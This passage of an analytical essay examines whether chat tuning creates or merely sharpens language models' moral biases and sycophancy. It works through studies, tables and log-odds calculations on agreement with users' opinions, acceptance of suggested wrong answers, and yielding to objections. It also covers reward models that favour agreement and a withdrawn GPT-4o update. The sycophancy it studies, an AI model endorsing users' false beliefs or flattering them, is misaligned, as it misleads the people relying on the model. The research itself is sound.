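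On evenly balanced dilemmas, sharpening could turn a slight preference for "no" into a large bias, so the sharpening account is plausible even if the base model's preference is small. If a base model says "no" 52% of the time under both wordings, an α of about 9 raises this to 67%. The chance of choosing a given action then differs by 34 points between the two wordings, about as much as the largest difference reported for the Reddit scenarios. If the base model says "no" 55% of the time, an α of 3.5 is enough.

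### Llama 3.1 with and without tuning

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of both biases by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 with its chat version and with Centaur, a Llama 3.1 base model that other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases likely arise from fine-tuning for chatbot use. Maier told Dolan more firmly that efforts to align the model for chatbot applications "induced the biases".

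If the base model had neither bias, pure sharpening cannot explain either one. The earlier figures also let us calculate how biased the base model would have to be for sharpening to explain omission bias. An average of 99.25% across four models means that Llama's own share was at least 97%, since none of the others could exceed 100%. If we again treat this as one typical question, and assume that the chat version helped half the time when helping required action, pure sharpening with α = 4 would require the base model to choose altruistic inaction at least 70% of the time, against 50% for altruistic action. With α = 10, the minimum would be 59%. Omission bias of that size should be visible in a reasonably large sample.

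As with DaVinci, the base model may also have seemed unbiased only because it did not follow the questions. Neither Dolan nor 404 Media gives the scores from the fourth study or explains how the researchers obtained the base model's answers. Formatting alone can change the answers to such questions. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral answers, and argues that earlier conclusions about these judgements are unreliable.

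Centaur was trained to answer experimental questions and did not show the biases, so training a model to answer does not inevitably produce them. This evidence is limited because the training also rewarded human-like choices, and people hardly favour "no". It could therefore have removed a preference that base Llama had. Centaur would also look unbiased if its answers depended little on a question's wording.

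### The word, its position and the verdict

Even a well-measured preference for "no" could reflect a preference for the word itself, for rejecting whatever the question proposes, or for the second option, since "no" usually comes second in "Answer yes or no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these explanations by reversing the question, the printed order and the labels independently. The study ran about 1.35 million trials, covering 20 dilemmas and ten recent models (none of them base models) in 23 configurations.

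The results differed greatly between models. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a contrast of −0.91 between the approving and opposing forms of a question. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and a preference for the option printed last for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a contrast of only −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it showed a preference of 0.42 for the verdict that affirmed the question. A preference for "no" is therefore not a general property of current tuned models. Cheung and colleagues tested older models, and the bias in the chat version of Llama could have come from the word, its position or the verdict.

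Huang also fitted a model of the answers that researchers could use to test for sharpening. It gives the probability of choosing a course of action under two opposite forms of a question as

σ((θ + m)/s) and σ((θ − m)/s)

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, which Huang estimated from ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. The number m is the pull of the response form, such as the word "no", and s measures how gradually the answer changes with the stance. When the stance is much stronger than the pull, the two forms get the same answer and the bias disappears. Huang found that the forms gave different answers mainly on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided.

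Pure sharpening with exponent α multiplies everything inside the brackets by α, which divides s by α and leaves m unchanged. An added preference for "no" changes m. This result is original. To apply it, researchers would estimate θ in the base model and use the same θ to fit m and s to the base and tuned answers. If they measured θ again in the tuned model, a change in that model's ratings could look like a change in m.

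A smaller s does not prove sharpening, since Huang found that reasoning could halve s in a model whose output temperature stayed near 1. A change in m would be more informative, because sharpening could not have produced the preference if m were close to zero in the base model but clearly not in the tuned model.

### Verdicts and missing figures

The cause of the framing effect is unknown. Determining it for OLMo and T5 would require the base models' scores on the same questions, preferably as log-odds.

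For omission bias and the preference for "no", the reported result fits a signature, because both biases were strong in the chat version of Llama 3.1 and absent from the base model. The support is weak without these figures:

1. the base and chat models' shares of "yes" and "no" for each wording, with confidence intervals;
2. the probability that each model gave to "yes" and "no" together, and the exact prompts;
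3. the base model's answers to dilemmas with an obvious answer;
4. the results with "yes" and "no" in both printed orders;
5. an estimate of α from neutral questions.

The first figure matters most. If the base model said "no" within a point or so of 50% of the time, sharpening would be an implausible explanation, but at 55% it would remain possible on balanced dilemmas. The natural place to look for these numbers is the public archive of Cheung and colleagues' code and data on the Open Science Framework, which is listed in Huang's references. A new experiment with Llama 3.1 could supply the rest, because Meta has released the weights of both versions.

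## Sycophancy before and after tuning

Researchers disagree about whether base models are sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) lists different studies that trace sycophancy to pretraining, to instruction tuning and to preference optimization. They disagree partly because the word covers several behaviours. A model can agree with a user's opinion, accept a wrong answer the user suggests, drop a correct answer when the user objects, or flatter someone who asks for advice. Tuning does not change all of these in the same way.

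### Two early measurements that disagree

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models agree with a user's opinions. In each item, a user gives a short biography that reveals a view on politics, philosophy or natural language processing research, then asks a question on that subject with two possible answers. A model that ignores the biography should side with the user about half the time. The large models sided with the user far more often, and the result was similar at every amount of RLHF, including none. Perez and colleagues found this worrying but perhaps expected, because internet text contains many conversations between people who already agree.

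The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2023) got a very different result from OpenAI's models. An early run on 200 to 400 of the research questions gave these figures:

| Model | Training | Agreement with the user | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| curie | Base | 48% | 45–51% |
| davinci | Base | 49% | 47–52% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 57% | 55–60% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Human-written examples | 53% | 51–55% |
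| text-curie-001 | Examples and top-rated outputs | 46% | 42–50% |
| text-davinci-001 | Examples and top-rated outputs | 60% | 57–63% |
| text-davinci-002 | Examples and top-rated outputs | 95% | 93–96% |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning | 93% | 90–95% |

One suggestion was that Anthropic's "zero steps" model was not a pure base model. In an earlier Anthropic recipe, the starting model first learned to behave as if its prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. Such a model might already expect assistants to agree with people. Perez replied that the 2022 paper had not used this step, so this explanation is probably wrong.

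The prompts also differed slightly, since Anthropic's ended with "I believe the best answer is" and nostalgebraist's did not. Adding that phrase in a later run changed davinci's result from 53.7% to 56.7% and that of davinci-002, OpenAI's replacement base model, from 53.5% to 52.6%. These changes are far too small to close the gap. The training text is a more likely cause, though nobody has shown this. OpenAI's base models may also be unusual. Yao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues that found sycophancy in Google's large PaLM base models, and more of it after instruction tuning.

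text-davinci-002 has the highest score in the table, though it had no reinforcement learning. Raters influenced it only by choosing text for it to imitate. That method alone cannot explain the score, because text-davinci-001 had the same kind of training and reached only 60%.

### Can sharpening turn 57% into 95%?

OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, so these two make a proper pair of base and tuned models. The calculations that follow are original.

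Suppose first that 57% is the probability of agreement on a single typical question. The log-odds before and after tuning are then

ln(0.57 / 0.43) ≈ 0.28 and ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

and sharpening needs an α of about 10. The ends of the two intervals allow anything from about 6 to 16. With α = 2.5, the temperature that largely repaired one RLHF model's calibration, agreement would rise only to 67%.

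But 57% is an average over many questions, and that sets a stricter limit. Sharpening cannot change a score built from top choices (ties aside), but it has a little more room if the study averages probabilities. Let s be the share of questions on which agreement is the base model's top choice. Sharpening can push agreement towards 100% on those questions. On the others it starts below 50% and can only fall. The sharpened average therefore stays below

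s + (1 − s)/2

and approaches s as α grows. To reach an average of 95%, s would have to be above 90%. An average of 57% does not rule that out, since a base model could lean very slightly towards the user on nearly every question.

So the kind of figure each study published matters. Perez said the 2022 paper counted the questions on which the agreeing answer was more probable. The figures by nostalgebraist are average probabilities, except that questions got an all-or-nothing score when the disagreeing answer was not among text-davinci-003's five most likely tokens, as was often the case. When Perez asked about the difference, nostalgebraist recalculated the 2023 results as the share of questions on which the agreeing answer was the top choice, and got very similar figures.

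If the same holds for code-davinci-002, its value of s is close to 57%. Sharpening could then never raise its average above 79%, so something other than sharpening must have produced most of the agreement in text-davinci-002.

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that the share of questions on which the model's top choice agreed with the user barely changed as RLHF continued. Sharpening would also keep that share flat, even while making each agreeing top choice much more probable. Their result is therefore not evidence that RLHF left the strength of the preference unchanged.

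### Opinion questions in newer models

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues to three open model families after each stage of training. Another language model judged whether each answer took the user's side, and the researchers dropped answers that took no clear side. The figures are the percentages of the remaining answers that agreed with the user.

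| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-optimized | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

These base models agree with users much more often than OpenAI's did, possibly because developers now add instruction-style text late in pretraining. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models and measured how much a user's opposing opinion raised the chance that a model reversed an earlier verdict. In OLMo-3 7B, this effect rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps after such text was added. A current "base" model may therefore have already learned a good deal about assistants. However, Apertus v1 8B's pretraining also included instruction-style text, and its score stayed low until supervised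 tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

Sharpening is a more plausible explanation here than it was for text-davinci-002. If we again treat each average as a single probability, getting from the base model's average to the final model's requires an α of 2.6 for SmolLM3, 2.9 for OLMo 3 and 2.8 for Tülu 3. These values are close together and of a plausible size, but they are meaningful only if the models sampled their answers instead of giving their top choices.

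The timing of the increase fits sharpening less well. Most of the increase came in mid-training for SmolLM3 and in instruction tuning for Tülu 3, while OLMo 3's largest jump, 11.7 points, came in the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In Tülu 3, preference optimization added 7.2 points, mainly on philosophy questions, where instruction tuning had barely changed agreement. Sharpening with a single α would not have raised agreement on different subjects at successive stages.

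Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimization is not the main cause of sycophancy, partly because the instruction-tuned models already had at least 85% of the final model's score on every test. On the opinion questions, this comparison overstates the share present after instruction tuning, because a model that ignores the user scores 50%. Counting only agreement above 50%, instruction-tuned OLMo 3 had 68% of the final model's level, and instruction-tuned Tülu 3 had 80%. Instruction tuning still appears important, but later stages did more than the original percentages indicate.

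Raters may also have influenced instruction tuning indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the instruction data came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference optimization, but they could not trace the raters' influence.

### How a preference for agreement becomes a reward

The alternative explanation to sharpening is that raters reward agreement. As evidence, Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. In the same study, people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers.

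A preference among raters does not automatically make a tuned model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues worked out when it does. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let A be 1 if an answer endorses that belief and 0 if it does not. If training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the probability of agreement changes by

Cov(A, e^(r/κ)) / Z

where the covariance is over the base model's own answers and Z is the average of e^(r/κ) over them. Agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers tend to carry the larger weights.

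Splitting the answers into two groups makes the condition easier to use. Let p be the base probability of agreement, m₁ the average of e^(r/κ) among agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average among correcting answers. The change is then

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

so only the sign of m₁ − m₀ determines the direction. In log-odds, the result takes the familiar form of a reward tilt (this step is original):

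tuned log-odds = ℓ + ln(m₁/m₀)

When the base model corrects the user 80% of the time on a prompt, the tuned model will agree with the user more than half the time if m₁ is more than four times m₀.

When the push towards reward is weak, the condition for agreement to rise is that agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting answers. When the push is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the result, so more optimization can reverse the direction of the change. We can put numbers on a case that Shapira and colleagues construct. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while correcting answers have a reward of 0 in 95% of cases and 5 in the rest. The mean reward is then 1 for agreeing answers and 0.25 for correcting ones. Starting from an even split, training with a weak push (κ = 10) raises agreement to 52%. Training with a strong push (κ = 1) lowers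 it to 25%, because the rare high-reward corrections now receive most of the probability.

The remaining step connects the raters' preferences to the reward. Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Shapira and colleagues take all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, convert the raters' preference in each pair to log-odds, and average the results. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the gap in mean reward between the two groups. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive when the average is large enough relative to the error.

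The average log-odds of agreement beating correction can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth, which are very bad, win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward is slightly higher for correction. How often raters pick the sycophantic answer is therefore not enough to predict what training will do.

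It is less clear why raters would favour agreement. They may find it kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem of shared mistakes is worst when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but they did not test this.

### Reward gaps in practice

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions to which Sharma and colleagues had added a user's wrong belief or a challenge. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to correct the user. Three open reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

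The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. So the rewards favoured correction on most prompts, but on a large minority they would push a model towards the user's mistake. The instructions may have distorted these figures, because they made the agreeing answers encouraging as well as wrong, and a reward model could have been responding to the tone. Shapira and colleagues did not control for sentiment or length.

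They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a larger N selects more strongly for reward without any training. As N grew, agreement with the user rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. The researchers had measured the gaps on answers from a different model, so the prediction carried over from one model to another. The test was still fairly easy to pass, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers.

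Sharpening ignores the reward, so it makes different predictions on some of these prompts.

| Starting model's leaning | Reward gap | Change in agreement under sharpening | Change in agreement under a reward tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Positive | Rises | Rises |
| Agrees | Negative | Rises | Falls |
| Corrects | Positive | Falls | Rises |
| Corrects | Negative | Falls | Falls |

The last column assumes a push weak enough for the mean gap to set the direction. Sharpening can't easily explain the fall on prompts with a negative gap unless the starting model already favoured correction there. It may have, because reward models tend to score familiar answers higher, so the sign of the gap could partly reflect which answer the starting model already favoured. Splitting both groups of prompts by the starting model's preferred answer would separate the two explanations, because their predictions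 differ only in the middle rows of the table.

This experiment started with an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. The model was more sycophantic overall after further reinforcement learning, which fits the theory. Neither result shows how sycophantic the base model was or how instruction tuning affected its sycophancy.

The best-known case outside the laboratory has the same limit. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, OpenAI attributed this to post-training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. That explanation describes a reward tilt, and OpenAI could see the training records. But the update started from a model that was already tuned, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether sharpening contributed without answer probabilities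 from before and after the update.

### A wrong answer suggested in the question

Yao and colleagues made the measurements needed to test for sharpening. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five families, each with a base model, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. The lead is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one, measured without the suggestion. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

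Pure sharpening multiplies the lead and the push by the same α. It therefore cannot change whether the push exceeds the lead, and the rate of switching should stay the same. (This derivation is original.)

Tuning multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, depending on the model and the dataset. The push did not grow by as large a factor, so tuned models switched to the suggested wrong answer less often than their base models did. For example, suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a push of 1.5, so it switches. If tuning raises the lead to 4 and the push to 3, the model keeps its answer, even though the user's words move its log-odds twice as far as before. Sharpening with α = 4 would have raised the lead to 4 and the push to 6, so the model would still switch.

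A study that counts changed answers would report that these models became less sycophantic, while one that measures the push in log-odds could report the opposite. Both would be correct about what they measured, but neither result is pure sharpening.

One part of the pattern, the order of suggestions by the size of their push, does look inherited from the base model. The researchers varied who made the suggestion and how strongly, from a professor to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. They then compared ten pairs of suggestions in every base model and its released versions, on four datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the suggestion with the larger push in the base model also had the larger push in the released version. Sharpening predicts this in all 200, since multiplying every push by α cannot change their order.

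Much of the shift toward a suggested answer comes from the mention of its letter rather than from trust in the user. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no evidence that B is correct, yet it produced between a third and three quarters of the effect of a user who insists on B. In the base models, a professor's claim or the user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of mentioning the letter. Tuning raised that addition to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 family, where the leads still grew. A sycophancy test that uses a bare question as its control will count the effect of mentioning a letter as deference.

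There is also some evidence inside the models that tuned models inherit sycophancy from their base models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of the ten early heads that contributed most to agreement after tuning were also in the base model's top ten, as were nine of the top ten late heads. The early heads had more than twice as much effect after tuning. Tuning therefore amplified something the base model already had, but amplification inside the network need not have the same effect as raising the output probabilities to a power.

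### An objection after the answer

The results change when the user waits for an answer and then objects. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no alternative. They sorted each model's questions into five groups by the size of the lead. Of the three base models that could be tested this way, two abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers in every group. The third, Qwen2.5, exceeded 20% only in the two groups with the smallest leads. The released models abandoned more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

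When a model abandons an answer, its top choice has changed, so the large increase in abandoned answers is consistent with a change that sharpening cannot produce. The researchers similarly conclude that the behaviour cannot be an amplification of something the base models do.

However, the base models may have kept their answers by copying them rather than by resisting the user. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) also found that base models kept their position in a debate more often than tuned ones, but noted that the base models tended to repeat the same output across turns. When the user's reply named another option, base Llama 3.1 switched to it about half the time, however large the lead of its original answer had been. This could also be copying, this time from the user. Base Mistral is better evidence of resistance, since it switched less often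 as that lead grew and never when it was most certain. Even if copying explains much of the base models' behaviour, sharpening does not explain how tuning ended it.

Studies disagree about which tuning stage is responsible for sycophancy. In Tülu 3, the instruction-tuned model was sycophantic most often, and preference optimization reduced the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at every stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate in OLMo-3-7B more than doubled during preference optimization and stayed high afterwards.

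In one set of 125,000 pairs used at that stage, the preferred answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. Nobody compared the two answers on any criterion, including agreement with the user. Training on these pairs alone led to more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by GPT. A reward tilt towards agreement can evidently arise without a rater who likes agreement, so a developer who finds this signature should examine the whole dataset, not just the human ratings.

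When the user argues for a wrong answer with invented evidence, the trend appears to reverse. Yang and colleagues used such rebuttals on mathematical and medical questions and measured how often models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. The rate fell from 65.9% in the base model to 42.6% in the final model for SmolLM3, from 78.4% to 67.9% for OLMo 3, and from 59.0% to 45.7% for Tülu 3. But after a rebuttal, base models without a chat template had to continue from the words "Revised Answer:", which suggest a change, while the tuned models received an ordinary chat message. Without a test that gives both the same prompt, the fall could be an effect of this difference in wording.

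### Whether the same questions stay vulnerable

Averages can hide a change in which questions a model gets wrong under pressure. Huang and Cai compared results question by question, using 240 short moral accounts, such as one about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another, so all checkpoints started from the same answer in each run. The user then stated an opinion, asked "Are you sure?" or said something neutral.

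For each account, they calculated how much the pressure raised the log-odds of reversing the verdict, compared with the neutral remark. Pure sharpening would multiply all 240 of the base model's numbers by the same factor, α, so the tuned model's numbers would be exactly proportional to them.

In a comparison of six released models, the researchers first predicted each model's results from how an earlier checkpoint answered without pressure. Adding the base model's response to pressure removed at most 15% of the remaining error. Adding the response of the model's own preference-optimized checkpoint removed 85% to 98% when the user stated an opinion, and 73% to 95% when the user only challenged the verdict. Using a different model tuned from the same base removed at most 44% and 25%, respectively. Noise in the base models' responses would lower their figure, but it is unlikely to explain so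 large a difference.

The results differed for five versions of OLMo-3 7B whose developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no supervised tuning first. Using the base model's response to pressure to predict theirs removed between 33% and 94% of the error. The upper end is close to what we would expect from sharpening. This suggests that supervised tuning strongly influences where a model will yield, though most released assistants are not made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

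The average probability of reversal rose between base and released model in some of the 29 lines of models and fell in others, with a median change of 0.11. Two models with similar averages can therefore yield on quite different questions, and comparing averages would miss most of what tuning did.

### Flattery in personal advice

Yang and colleagues also tested what they call social sycophancy, the tendency to protect users' self-image. The prompts included requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be at fault. A language model judged whether each answer validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise.

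The average sycophancy score rose from 41.2% to 74.5% in SmolLM3, from 52.9% to 86.8% in OLMo 3 and from 47.5% to 74.0% in Tülu 3. Most of the increase came with instruction tuning, when validation and indirectness rose sharply. Base models already accepted doubtful premises nearly as often as tuned ones.

A rise from 41% to 75% does not rule out sharpening, because these scores average thousands of questions and there are many ways to write a validating or a blunt reply. The base models also received a plain question-and-answer prompt instead of a chat. Warm, indirect advice rose suddenly after training on assistant conversations, so the models seem to have learned it there, but the scores do not prove this.

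### Verdicts by type of sycophancy

| Type | Verdict | Measurement that would test it best |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with an opinion, text-davinci-002 | Fits a signature | Share of questions on which code-davinci-002's top choice was agreement |
| Agreeing with an opinion, newer open models | Undecided | Probabilities of both options, question by question |
| Accepting a wrong answer in the question | Fits a signature, but as a decrease | Growth of the lead and the push on the same questions |
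| Giving way to a bare objection | Fits a signature | Base model's replies to objections against its wrong answers |
| Giving way to invented evidence | Undecided | The same prompt for base and tuned models |
| Flattery in advice | Undecided | A version with two fixed answers |

The first conclusion assumes that code-davinci-002's top-choice share is close to its average probability, as it was for the models in the later recalculation. The test proposed for bare objections would show whether a base model's answer is affected by the objection at all. A model that also never changes its wrong answers is probably repeating itself, so its low score would be weak evidence of how it responds to users.
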